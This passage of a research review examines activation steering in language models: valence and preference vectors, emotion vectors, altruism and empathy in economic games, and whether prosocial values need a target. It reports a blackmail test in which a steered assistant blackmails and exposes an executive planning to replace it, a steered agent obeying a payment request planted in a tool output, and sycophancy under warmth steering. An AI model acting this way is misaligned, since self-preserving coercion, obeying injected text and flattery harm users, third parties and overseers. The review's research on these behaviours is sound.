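Steering might make a zone more or less attractive only because any disturbance makes it stand out. To check this, Berg and Kaiser compared the valence vector with 24 random directions of the same length, whose effects were much smaller and centred near zero. They also built vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models with a robust effect, these vectors moved the choice less than the valence vector did. Some shifted the choice the same way whether Berg and Kaiser added or subtracted them, which looks more like a reaction to being steered than a response to the concept.

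Steering might also just make the model more likely to output the zone's label. To test this, Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid. If steering only promoted a label, the model would name that zone more often in answer to both questions. Instead, the effect reversed in every model that had shown one. They then took half the difference between the two effects, which, like Shih and colleagues' S, keeps only the part that follows the meaning of the question. On this measure, the valence vector beat all 24 random directions in all seven models, though in Qwen3-32B the whole effect came from the question about avoiding.

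Steering also did not work by scrambling what the model had read. Most models could still repeat a passage about the steered zone word for word, although Gemma and Mistral got worse at this at high doses. Even without the passages, when each visit consisted of a zone's label and an empty reply, the effect remained positive in every model, and it was larger than the effect of the random directions in every model except Gemma.

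Berg and Kaiser also built caches that combined steered keys with unsteered values, and unsteered keys with steered values. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, values accounted for most of it in Qwen3-14B, and both contributed in OLMo-2-32B. The toy example above best fits models where values matter more, because it assumes that steering changes the content that attention retrieves. Where keys matter more, steering may instead change how strongly the later question's tokens attend to each passage.

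The effect also depends on training. Berg and Kaiser ran the test on versions of OLMo-2-32B from four successive training stages. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, grew somewhat when the model learned from example answers, and reached roughly its final size during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The valence vectors from the four stages were almost identical, with cosines above 0.995, so the base model already had the direction but hardly used it to choose between zones. Adding a vector in the right place therefore creates a preference only if later layers use what the vector leaves behind.

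### Who picks up the preference

In these experiments, the target is a zone, and the position of the steering determines which one. It is less clear who holds the attitude. In the text, the model itself visits the zones, so the cache might record that the model felt good in K7 or that K7 is a good place.

Berg and Kaiser separated these by rewriting the visits so that a person called Maya makes them. They steered only the passages, then asked the model about its own choice. If the cache recorded how the model felt, steering Maya's visits should have had little effect. The table shows the effect of steering Maya's visits divided by the effect of steering the model's own:

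| Question to the model | OLMo-2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue in or leave a zone, combined | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Continue only | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Leave only | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Which zone to be sent to or avoid, combined | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |

On the main measure, in the first row, Maya's visits mattered almost exactly as much as the model's own. But all three models favoured their own visits when asked where to continue, and Maya's when asked which zone to leave. Llama-3.1-8B also gave its own visits noticeably more weight in the last row, so the near-equality in the first row shouldn't be taken too literally.

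A second experiment put both visitors in the same conversation, with three visits each to every zone. Each passage served as the model's visit in one conversation and as Maya's in another, so the wording couldn't favour either visitor. Steering the model's own visits influenced its choice somewhat more than steering Maya's did, and the ratio on the combined measure fell to 0.88 in OLMo-2-32B and 0.80 in Qwen2.5-32B. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone Maya would choose, steering her visits had more influence.

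This could mean that the cache partly records whose experience was good, or simply that the model attends more to the visits of whoever is choosing. In OLMo-2-32B, random directions also had a larger effect when applied to the chooser's visits, which supports the second explanation because random directions don't represent pleasantness.

Berg and Kaiser also asked about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Steering moved the predictions for Sam at least as much as it moved the model's own choice. They conclude that the steered state mainly becomes a value of the zone, available to anyone choosing. They also mention a less flattering interpretation, that the model fails to account for Sam knowing nothing about the zones.

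On either interpretation, the vector adds pleasantness, its position determines the target, and the later question determines the holder. This resembles Mendelovici's account of directed emotion, in which the property binds to the representation of the object, not to the person who has the emotion.

### One vector, used both ways

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied the same steering vector locally and globally. They used Gemma-3-27B's choices to estimate how much it valued each of several thousand tasks, then trained a probe to predict these estimates from its activations. The probe's weights served as the steering vector.

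Adding the vector at the words for one task and subtracting it at the words for another gave the model a probability of about 0.99 of choosing the first task. Reversing the signs lowered this to about 0.01. Random directions had no effect. Local steering also worked while the model was playing other characters, including an evil one. The evil character chose a harmless task over a harmful one when the vector was added at the words for the harmless task.

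When Gilg and colleagues steered everywhere in open-ended conversations, what the model favoured depended on the character the prompt had set up, whereas it had depended on the position of the steering when they marked a particular task. Positive steering seemed to make the model more evil when it played the evil character and more contrarian when it played a contrarian one. With the ordinary assistant, it changed the model's behaviour but not how evil it was.

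Gilg and colleagues also varied where in a prompt they applied the vector. They wrote nine long prompts in which a routine request hides an ethical problem, such as an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and a harmless version of each. Without steering, the model never raised an ethical concern about the harmless versions. It raised one 49% of the time when they subtracted the vector at the passage where the problem would have been, and 2% of the time when they subtracted it at a neutral passage of similar length. Each scenario had only five trials per condition, but the contrast is large, and the two tests differ only in where the steering occurs.

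The method didn't produce a similar swing in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. Its success in Gemma-3-27B is more surprising, because Gemma was one of the two exceptions in the zone experiments. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Gilg and colleagues found that steering in Gemma worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, while Berg and Kaiser steered at layer 31. The vectors also differ, so this is only a guess.

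### When the context has to choose

With global steering, any target for the anger has to come from the text. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with emotion vectors on the question "What just happened?", which mentions nobody. Under the "angry" vector, the model asked for more context, and the only sign of anger was the word "THIS" in capitals. It didn't describe a quarrel from the stories used to derive the vector. This is modest evidence that the vector doesn't encode a particular opponent.

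In the blackmail test, the AI assistant Alex has an obvious opponent in Kyle, an executive whose affair it discovers. In one version, Kyle is also in charge of replacing Alex. Sofroniew and colleagues added the "angry" vector throughout, which increased blackmail at a low strength. At a higher strength, Alex was too furious to bargain, wrote "Let him BURN" and exposed the affair to the whole company.

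Kyle is also the victim under other vectors. Strongly subtracting the "calm" vector often led to the same company-wide email. If two different edits produce the same victim, the story probably determines who the victim is. Testing this properly would require a matched version of the story in which a different executive threatens Alex and Kyle is a bystander.

Berg and Kaiser also used a form of global steering. They steered OLMo-2-32B throughout its replies and gave it a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment". The model used the tool in about 35% of rounds under full negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under random directions. The prompt presented the adjustment as something to act against, so the result doesn't show what the model would have done with several possible targets.

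In one anecdote from 2024, a steered model directed hostility at itself. Anthropic researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature related to hatred and slurs in an earlier Claude model, and they forced that feature to 20 times its maximum value. The model alternated between writing racist text and attacking itself for it, at one point calling itself "a deplorable bot". The researchers found the response unnerving and thought it suggested some sort of internal conflict.

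A simpler explanation is that, after the first outburst, the model's own text was the most obvious thing in the conversation to hate. But the model had also been trained to condemn racism, so its self-criticism could have come from that training and not from the feature. We can't distinguish these explanations from a single output, without a comparison that varies who else is present.

### General liking or hostility to someone

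The local experiments could all be about liking and disliking in general. A model that had come to find an activity boring, frightening or disgusting would choose it less often, just as a hostile one would. Sofroniew and colleagues' data support this reading, since the more pleasant the emotion, the more strongly its vector's score was associated with preferred activities (r = 0.76). In the zone experiments, the vector mixes four pleasant states and four unpleasant ones, so it can hardly express hostility in particular. A value that Sam picks up without having visited the zone also looks more like a good or bad mark on a place than anyone's attitude to it.

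The descriptions of activities are the best evidence against this interpretation. Under the "hostile" vector the model was insulting, not just gloomy or bored, so local steering still produced something more specific than dislike. But the insults were aimed at people, and at high strength they had nothing to do with the activity. So although the descriptions show hostility, they don't show that it has a stable target. Only the choices show a stable target, and they don't show that the attitude toward it is hostility.

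Steering at a person's name raises a further difficulty that is harder to see with zones and activities. A zone can't be hostile to anyone, so an unpleasant vector at its tokens can only make it less attractive, but a person such as Ben can be either hostile or the target of hostility. In Sofroniew and colleagues' sentences about two people, the emotion directions marked the person who had the emotion, so adding a "hostile" vector at Ben's name might make him the holder of the hostility instead of its target. The same problem may also affect the activities. The one with the highest "hostile" score was helping someone stalk and harass an ex-partner, and much of that hostility is part of the activity rather than directed at it.

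A scene with neutral passages about Anna, Ben and a waiter could separate these possibilities. The researcher would add the "hostile" vector only in Ben's passage, switch it off, and ask what happens next:

| What steering at Ben's passage produces | Does Anna avoid Ben? | Does Anna insult Ben? | Does Ben insult Anna? | Does a stranger avoid Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dislike of Ben | More | Little change | Little change | More |
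| Anna's hostility to Ben | More | More | Little change | Little change |
| Ben's own hostility | Probably more | Mainly in reply | More | Only after seeing him behave badly |

The researcher should repeat the test with an equally unpleasant fear vector. If fear and hostility produce the same behaviour, the steering position has supplied someone to dislike, but the vector hasn't added a particular attitude. The researcher should also try the "hostile" vector in Anna's passage. If Anna then attacks whoever has offended her, steering at a person's words determines who holds the attitude, but the scene still has to supply its target.

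## What steering toward altruism and warmth has been shown to do

Researchers have also steered models towards attitudes such as altruism, empathy and love. A steered model may give more to others, expect others to give more, or agree more with whoever is speaking to it. These are different effects, and most experiments measure only one of them, in a setting where only one person could benefit.

Tests of altruism often use the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another player who has no say. Since a purely selfish player would keep everything, economists treat the amount given as a measure of altruism. People give about 28% on average.

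### Altruism features in the Dictator Game

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this game in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompts told the model it was a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker, paired with "another player", and asked how much of $100 it would give. It gave an average of 49.1% under the generous prompt, 22.1% under the selfish one, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.

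To find out what changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation h down into features:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. Of the millions of features in this study, one promotes the word "split" and another promotes "zero". Zhang and colleagues measured how far the difference between the generous and selfish activations pointed along each feature's direction. They kept the features that gave consistent results across nine pairs of prompts, then selected the 2,048 strongest.

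They first tested these features by activation patching. While the model read the generous prompt, they replaced the values of selected features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 features that were relatively active on reasoning tasks, such as maths problems, reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing 327 features that were relatively active on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, reduced it by only 1.0 point. The opposite replacement increased giving under the selfish prompt.

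Features that promote words about dividing money had a large effect, while features that promote emotional words, such as "hate" or "fun", had little. Giving in this game therefore doesn't seem to depend much on whether the model represents warm feelings.

The steering vector combines the feature differences. If the generous prompt raises the "split" feature by 2 and lowers the "zero" feature by 2, those two features contribute 2d_split − 2d_zero to the vector. With neither persona in the prompt, adding the vector moved the model towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved the model towards giving nothing.

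The same vector also worked in games that Zhang and colleagues hadn't used to build it. In the Trust Game, a player sends money to a recipient, who receives triple the amount and may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. It also contributed more to a pot shared with three other players when the vector was added, and less when it was subtracted. Its numerical answers to three trick questions hardly changed, so the vector doesn't simply alter numbers.

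### A fair split or more for the other player

The Ultimatum Game gives a better idea of what this vector contains. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Adding the vector increased both the model's offers as proposer and the smallest offer it would accept as responder.

A responder who cared only about the other player would accept any offer, because rejecting one costs that player money. Demanding more makes sense if the vector represents a fair division between two players. That would also fit the features for "split" and the move towards equal shares in the Dictator Game. Steering might instead favour numbers near the middle of the allowed range. One of the trick questions is slight evidence against this, since its tempting wrong answer is half of a number in the question, but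 the question isn't about dividing anything.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector from Qwen 2.5-7B's answers to 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering. The model answered under five instructions to put others first and five to favour self-interest, and the vector is the difference of means between the two kinds of response. In the Dictator Game, the model gave an unnamed "Agent 2" an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3, which is more than a preference for equal shares can fully explain.

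The model's reasons also changed, with the word "kind" appearing 0.02 times per response without steering and 1.1 times at a strength of 3. Subtracting the vector was less reliable. It made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that the model's offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction.

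The dilemmas involve different beneficiaries, none of them Agent 2, so the vector doesn't depend on one particular recipient. It could still contain "other people" as a broad target. This is more likely than it would be for hostility, because hostile and friendly scenes can be about the same person, while here one set of answers favours other people and the other favours whoever is deciding. If the model records who benefits, subtracting one set from the other would leave some of that information in the vector, which could then mean something like "others rather than me". This is an inference from the design, and Sun and Zhang didn't test it.

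In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to steer separate motives for giving. Llama 3 8B made 240 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner, with five repetitions of each. A regression on the choices estimated the weight the model put on self-interest, competition, avoiding unequal payoffs, and social welfare. Steering with a fixed direction at selected attention heads raised the weight on avoiding inequality from 0.085 to 0.567 and the weight on social welfare from 0.086 to 0.461. With a version of their own method, which selects among several directions based on the current activation, these weights were 0.561 and 0.527.

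Steering can therefore strengthen both motives, but these scores measure only how well it strengthened the motive it targeted. To show that the vectors are distinct, a researcher would also have to check whether steering towards social welfare increases the dislike of inequality. As in the other games, the partner is a single person, and the model is given no information about them.

### Forgiving words and forgiving choices

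Sun and Zhang also built a forgiveness vector from answers that favoured second chances and answers that favoured caution and accountability. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate how forgiving each response was, and separately recorded what the steered model chose to do. Adding the vector raised the ratings in every game, but in several games the choices became less forgiving.

In one version of the Trust Game, Agent 2 had previously kept all the money. The strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and cautiously sent around $30. Without steering, the model was more likely to express sympathy for Agent 2's difficulties and focus on what it could gain by investing. The same reversal occurred in a game where the model could pay $5 to make Agent 2 lose $15 as punishment for taking too much.

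The altruism vector produced a smaller gap between rating and payment when the model had to compensate Agent 2 for an earlier loss. As the vector's strength rose from 0 to 5, the altruism rating tripled but the payment rose by only half. An experiment on whom a vector favours should therefore record what each person receives, because a warm response may leave its recipient no better off.

Two of the forgiveness games do involve a choice between people. In one, the model chooses a Trust Game partner from Agent 2, who returned a fair share in eight of ten past games, and Agent 3, who did so in only two. Forgiveness steering made this choice less forgiving. In the other, the model splits a $100 investment between an Agent 2 who previously returned half of the tripled money and an Agent 3 who returned nothing.

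These games nearly provide the comparison between two targets that the steering claim needs, but they never swap the agents' names and records. If steering moved money from Agent 3 to Agent 2, it could have made the model favour Agent 2 or attend more closely to the agents' records. Swapping the records would separate these explanations. The money is also an investment, so the model could favour the reliable partner without being kinder to them.

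### Giving more and expecting more

A model can expect generosity from others without being generous itself. Sun and Zhang built a vector for expected altruism from instructions to assume people are helpful and instructions to assume they are selfish. They reversed the games, so the model predicted how much Agent 2 would give it. The new vector changed these predictions more than the original altruism vector did, and more consistently in the intended direction.

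The two vectors are therefore partly distinct. They differ in who is altruistic, much as the present-speaker and other-speaker directions differ in who has an emotion. However, the comparison covers only predictions, and the evidence would be stronger if the original vector also had the larger effect on the model's own giving.

In the reversed games the model is the recipient, although the instructions describe people as helpful in general. A researcher could also ask the model how much Agent 2 will give Agent 3. If steering raises the expected amount only when the model is the recipient, the vector represents kindness towards the model. If it raises both amounts equally, the vector more likely represents a belief that people are kind.

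In several games, a player might give out of generosity or because they expect a return. In the Trust Game, sending $40 gives the other player $120, so the sender profits if the other player returns more than a third of it. The large increase that Zhang and colleagues found in this game could reflect greater generosity, greater trust or both. Their Dictator Game result is clearer because the recipient can't return anything.

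*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compares sparse autoencoder features, probes and persona prompts, using the Ultimatum Game to measure altruism. A selfish player may offer more in this game to avoid a rejection, so a larger offer doesn't necessarily mean that the model cares more about the other player.

### Empathy for the person asking for help

Studies of empathy usually involve someone in distress instead of an anonymous player. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, used posts by people seeking support and scored replies for three qualities: acknowledging feelings, showing understanding of the situation, and asking questions that invite the person to say more. For each quality, they took the difference of means between 100 replies that had it and 100 that didn't.

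All three vectors worked in the three models tested, but they interfered with one another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for asking questions raised its own score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 but lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.225. So there may be no single direction that makes a reply more empathetic in every respect. The empathy is always directed at the person who wrote the post, and the experiments don't show how the vectors would affect empathy toward anyone else mentioned in it.

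*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) builds a vector from supportive and dismissive texts, then adds it at the last 15 token positions. In one example, the supportive speaker is sorry and there to listen, while the dismissive speaker calls for a rational look at what to do next. Because both texts address the reader as "you", the addressee would largely cancel out with additive tags, but with a tensor code the vector would contain support for whoever "you" refers to.

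The effects on empathy can also be modest. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) steered three models along a direction for sharing another person's feelings while they answered 40 emotional prompts and 10 neutral ones. An automated classifier scored the replies from 0 to 2. The score rose by 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B, about 26% of the gap between its unsteered scores on emotional and neutral prompts. It rose by 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. Jisun could not establish that people would notice the change, because a panel of six raters did little better than chance on practice pairs that differed in warmth.

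Almost all of the increase in these tests came from the emotional prompts. A vector that only added affectionate words should have affected responses to the neutral ones too. The result suggests that the vector has more effect when the prompt contains someone to empathize with, though there were few neutral prompts. Such a vector could have no target of its own, or its target could be "a person in distress".

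In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) tested whether models would abandon a task to help someone. The steering vector came from responses that put human wellbeing first and responses that put efficiency first. Steering succeeded in 50% to 87.5% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the scenario and layer. In one scenario, the model is collecting coins when it sees someone being harassed. In example outputs, the model stops to support the victim when steered toward empathy and continues its mission when steered the other way.

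That scene contains both a victim and a harasser, so the steered model did more than help whoever was present. But the scene makes it obvious who needs help, and Cadile did not test scenes where this was less clear. The vector also may not represent empathy. For Phi-3, another model in the study, empathetic texts had negative scores on the empathy probe, though less negative than the other texts. Cadile therefore suggests that the probe may measure an absence of focus on the task. A useful control would interrupt the task with something that needs no help, such as a street musician. If the steered model stopped for that too, this would suggest that it was easily distracted rather than kind.

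### "Loving" and agreement

Steering a model toward warmth can make it more likely to agree with whatever the user believes. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in conversations where it could either hold its position or give in to the user. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy. Subtracting these vectors reduced it but made the replies harsher. Adding the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" vector also made the replies harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

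In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and selective memory as explanations, proposed a way to test the belief, and recommended talking to someone about the anxiety. With the "loving" vector added at a strength of 0.1, Claude called the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible" and encouraged the user to paint happier scenes. With the vector subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly than it had without steering.

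The steered reply is more affectionate, but it reinforces a belief that frightens the user and drops the advice to get help. A vector that increased concern for the user's interests should have kept that advice, so in this case the "loving" vector changed how the model treated the user's claim at least as much as how it treated the user.

The "loving" vector's activity without steering is consistent with this. When a user said that their dead grandfather was communicating through flickering lights, the vector's activity was high while Claude acknowledged the comfort this gave and lower while it gently offered another explanation.

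Still, the model can disagree with a user while its "loving" vector is active. In another prompt, a user has stopped talking to most people in favour of the AI and asks it not to object. The vector was highly active just before the reply, yet the model said plainly that the isolation was worrying. The training that turned the base model into an assistant had made "weary" and "gloomy" more active on this prompt and "elated" less active. Other emotions active at the same time may therefore affect whether a loving reply also agrees with the user.

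The examples don't show whether steering toward "loving" makes the model side with the user or agree more in general. Buchan's method of presenting users on both sides of a question would help, because it includes users who are right. Another test would attribute the belief to someone other than the user. For example, a user might doubt his brother's claim that he can predict disasters by painting, and ask what to tell him. The steered model would support the user's doubts if steering makes it try to please the user, but it might defend the brother's claim if steering makes it more agreeable in general, even though the brother isn't in the conversation.

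### Choosing between recipients

Experiments on human altruism often vary the recipient's group. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) describes Dictator Games in which people give more to supporters of their own political party than to those of a rival party. It tests models for this bias by giving them a description of a person to simulate, then measuring the difference between the average amounts they give to the two groups. No steering experiment on altruism or empathy seems to have made this comparison. Abdurahman and colleagues measured bias towards one's own group in their simulated town, but their steering tests rated only hostility towards the other group.

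The same measure would suit a steering experiment. Suppose an unsteered model, playing a supporter of one party, gives $30 to a fellow supporter and $20 to a rival. The amounts below are invented to show what different vectors might do:

| Effect of the vector | Fellow supporter | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| Raises every gift by the same amount | $45 | $35 | $10 |
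| Magnifies the existing preference | $45 | $30 | $15 |
| Favours the fellow supporter's party | $50 | $20 | $30 |
| Favours equal shares | $50 | $50 | $0 |

A larger difference wouldn't prove that the vector contains a target, since steering could magnify a preference that comes from the prompt. The researcher would also need to test the model while it plays a supporter of the other party. A magnified preference would then switch to the other recipient, while a vector that contained one particular party would keep favouring that party. A vector containing the role "a member of my own group" would switch too, so detecting that role would require a further test with groups towards which the unsteered model shows no bias.

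Separate games with one recipient each would not reveal whether a vector favours whoever the prompt mentions most. The model could instead divide $100 among itself, Agent 2 and Agent 3, with a prompt that includes a neutral paragraph about Agent 2 in some trials and Agent 3 in others. If the extra money goes to whichever agent the paragraph describes, the vector favours whoever is prominent in the text. If both agents gain equally in all trials, the vector's effect is closer to generosity towards everyone present.

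Some steering methods change a model's activations differently in different contexts, instead of adding a fixed vector. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, do this by training small changes to the model's attention weights. Such a method could make a model favour a different recipient in each prompt without storing any of them. Jafari and colleagues used it to steer six models towards five emotions, including happiness and anger, in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games. They awarded points when behaviour shifted in the same direction as in people. The models scored between 15 and 22 out of 30, where guessing the direction at random would score 15 on average. These games again had only one other player, so they show whether an emotion changed the model's decisions, but not whom it would favour if it had to choose.

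## Whether a prosocial value needs a target, and how steering could give it one

A developer who adds a "caring" vector to a model presumably wants the model to treat people better. If the vector contains no target, that may not happen when people's interests conflict. The argument has four steps:

1. A steered value that has no target of its own takes one from the context.
2. In many decisions, the interests of the user, a third party and the developer conflict.
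3. The context may make the wrong party salient, so that the model cares most about someone other than the person with the most at stake.
4. A warmer model therefore need not treat the people affected by its decisions any better.

The conclusion is only that warmth can fail to help, so one clear case would establish it. No steering experiment seems to have measured how often warmth fails.

### Testing each step

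There is fairly good evidence that context can supply a target. For example, when researchers added a vector for preferences throughout a conversation, the model's preferences depended on the character it was playing. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) found something similar for trust in *TrustMI*. They built 2,000 conversations in which an assistant could rely on a user's claim that it could not check, or complete the same request without doing so. They then trained a set of vectors, one per layer, that made trusting replies more likely.

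All these conversations were about trust in a user. But when the researchers tested the vectors on agents, they applied them to every user turn and every tool output (text that a program returns to the model). In one example, a list of bank transactions contained a planted message asking for a payment. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model made the payment when the researchers added the vectors and ignored the message when they subtracted them. So the vectors probably aren't limited to trust in the user, though they could have a broader target, such as whoever wrote the text. Because the researchers steered user turns and tool outputs together, we can't tell from this example which of the two mattered.

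Context can supply a target for a value that lacks one, but the value may never acquire one. For example, a vector for warmth could simply add affectionate words that benefit nobody.

Conflicts of interest are easy to find, but it is hard to say how common they are. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example of a platform that takes money from payday lenders while its chatbot answers questions about small-business loans. Developers also expect users' wishes to conflict with the wellbeing of third parties. In guidance for Claude that is partly reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic compares the model to a contractor who follows the client's wishes but still obeys the safety codes that protect other people.

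The best evidence that models can favour the wrong party comes from healthcare. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 cases for *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, in which a parent, pet owner or adult child asks a model playing a doctor or vet for advice about someone else's care. The medical facts stay the same across versions of a case, but the user asks a neutral question in some and wants an option that is worse for the patient in others.

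Over five turns, this preference made models switch from appropriate to inappropriate care more often than neutral follow-up questions did, by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 had switched in 7.1% of cases by its first reply, 42.0% by its second and 70.2% by its fifth.

In 112 cases about older adults, Mishra and colleagues also varied whether the same preference came from the patient or from the patient's adult child. Patients can turn down care for reasons of their own, so a model that kept track of whose interests were at stake should have given the child's preference less weight. The preference had similar effects whoever expressed it, with no statistically clear difference overall. When the child was asking, the models often failed to ask what the patient wanted.

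Mishra and colleagues didn't steer the models, and either salience or a general tendency to comply with requests could explain their result equally well. Under either explanation, these models tend to favour the user, and a caring vector would have to counteract that.

Some evidence suggests that warmth would strengthen it instead. The "loving" vector made Claude agree with users more. Prompts for empathy may have a similar effect. *MATE* (2025) describes a prompt that told a model to use a more colloquial tone and to offer empathy when the user's concern fitted the model's persona. Signs of agreement in the replies rose by 98% when the user and the persona were similar and by 25% when they weren't. Because the prompt also changed the tone, the empathy instruction may not explain the whole increase. Neither experiment involved a user who stood to gain at someone else's expense, so the conclusion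 about third parties is still an inference.

### A thought experiment about an elderly relative

The following case is a thought experiment, and its numbers are invented. A user is behind on rent and wants money from an elderly aunt, who has already refused twice. The user asks a model to write a message saying that the family will stop visiting unless she pays. "More caring" could mean several things here:

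| Whom the model cares about | What it might do |
|---|---|
| The user, by granting their wishes | Write the message and make it more persuasive |
| The user, by protecting their interests | Warn that the threat could end the relationship, and suggest other help with the rent |
| The aunt | Refuse to write the threat and ask why she said no |
| The developer | Refuse to discuss the matter, to avoid bad publicity |
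| Everyone affected | Help the user explain the problem honestly, in a way that leaves the aunt free to refuse |

The model could give any of these replies in the same warm tone, so a warmth rating wouldn't distinguish them. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude also shouldn't treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe, even if refusing to discuss the matter looks safest for the developer.

The effect of steering depends on whose interests gain weight. Suppose the model chooses the reply with the highest value of w_U·U + w_A·A. U and A are the benefits to the user and the aunt, and w_U and w_A are the weights that the model gives them. The threat has U = 4 and A = −5, the honest request has U = 2 and A = 1, and refusing to discuss it has U = −1 and A = 0:

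| Weight on user | Weight on aunt | Threat | Honest request | Refusal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | Honest request |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 12 | −4 | Honest request |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 9 | −4 | Threat |
| 1 | 4 | −16 | 6 | −1 | Honest request |

In this example, caring more about both people by the same factor, such as four, doesn't change the choice, but caring more about the user alone leads to a harmful choice once the user's weight is more than three times the aunt's.

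Even if the aunt is the target, the model still has to work out from the situation what is good for her. If she were about to send her savings to a fraudster, a model that cared about her might help the user press her quite hard not to.

### Objections

Someone might reply that a prosocial value needs no particular target, because the ideal is impartial benevolence, which favours nobody. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) provide some support for this. They trained a model on a small number of synthetic documents designed to encourage compassion towards animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for an equivalent model trained on instructions and answers. It also showed more concern for humans, so compassion can evidently spread beyond the beneficiaries in the training examples.

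But benevolence towards everyone does have a target, a very wide one. In the thought experiment, it means raising both weights, which requires the model to register that the aunt is affected even though she isn't in the conversation. A vector for general warmth doesn't guarantee this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also changed the model by training, which could affect how it recognizes who is at risk as well as how much weight it gives them. Even then, the compassion may not fully last. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Brazilek and Seawell, 2026) reports that standard training for helpfulness weakened compassion from earlier training, more in some domains than in others.

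Another objection is that negative attitudes need targets more than positive ones do. This has some merit, since a story about hostility nearly always needs someone to be hostile to. And if only one person is affected, kindness is unlikely to be directed at the wrong person.

However, both kinds of attitude can have a target or lack one, and altruism (favouring others over oneself) may depend on its target even more than hostility does. A misdirected positive attitude can also do harm when interests conflict. Kindness to the user could cost the aunt her savings, and in the bank example more trust meant sending money to a stranger. If warmth exists more easily without a target, that is worrying, because a model can then sound kinder without helping anybody.

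A third reply is that the vector doesn't need a target because the rest of the model can choose one well. Cadile's steered model, for example, helped the victim of harassment, not the harasser. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, all but one of the models with results in all three areas of care gave appropriate advice in at least 88% of cases when the user first asked a neutral question. The models could usually identify what was good for the patient. But they did much worse when the user kept pressing for something else, which is when the choice of target matters most. The reply also assumes that steering doesn't impair the model's ability to choose a target, and it may.

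### How steering can redirect attention

To choose the right target, a model has to notice the relevant words, such as the statement that the aunt has refused. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, show that steering can draw attention away from such words. They studied steering that adds a vector r to the queries in attention. This changes the score of each earlier token j from sⱼ to:

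s̃ⱼ = sⱼ + λ(r · kⱼ)/√d

Here kⱼ is the token's key, λ is the steering strength and d is the key's dimension. The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so steering shifts attention unless it changes every score by the same amount.

Suppose the aunt's refusal has the key (1, 0), the user's rent has the key (0, 1), and the query is (2, 1). Ignoring the division by √d, their scores are 2 and 1, so the refusal gets 73% of the attention and the rent 27%. Adding r = (0, 2) to the query changes the scores to 2 and 3, which reverses the percentages. The model now takes in more about the rent than about the refusal, even though the text is the same.

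In texts averaging about 250 tokens, the researchers found that fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to less important ones, and this effect grew with steering strength. In one example, the output of a model steered towards seeking power incorrectly said that a maths problem didn't give the price of a pizza. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering the queries lowered average accuracy on school maths problems from 75.2% to 22.5%.

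Preventing all changes in attention also removed most of the steering effect, so redirecting attention seems to be part of how this kind of steering works. In the 20% of attention heads most at risk, Luo and colleagues therefore removed only the parts of the vector that moved attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. Accuracy recovered to 66.6%, and the steering kept over 95% of its effect.

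A caring vector might similarly make a model overlook the aunt's refusal, but nobody has measured how steering affects attention to different people. The analysis also covers only vectors added to queries. A vector added to the residual stream changes queries, keys and values together, which makes its effect on attention harder to isolate. The correction might not protect the aunt either, because it allows attention to move among important tokens. If the rent and the refusal both count as important, attention could still shift from the refusal to the rent.

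### Ways to supply a target

If the context can't be relied on, a developer could try to specify who should benefit. The available methods differ in what determines the beneficiary:

| Method | What determines who benefits | Have experiments varied the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the words about one party | The position of the edit | Yes, for places, tasks and activities |
| Choosing among several vectors | Which examples the input resembles | No |
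| Training changes to attention | What the trained weights respond to in the text | No |
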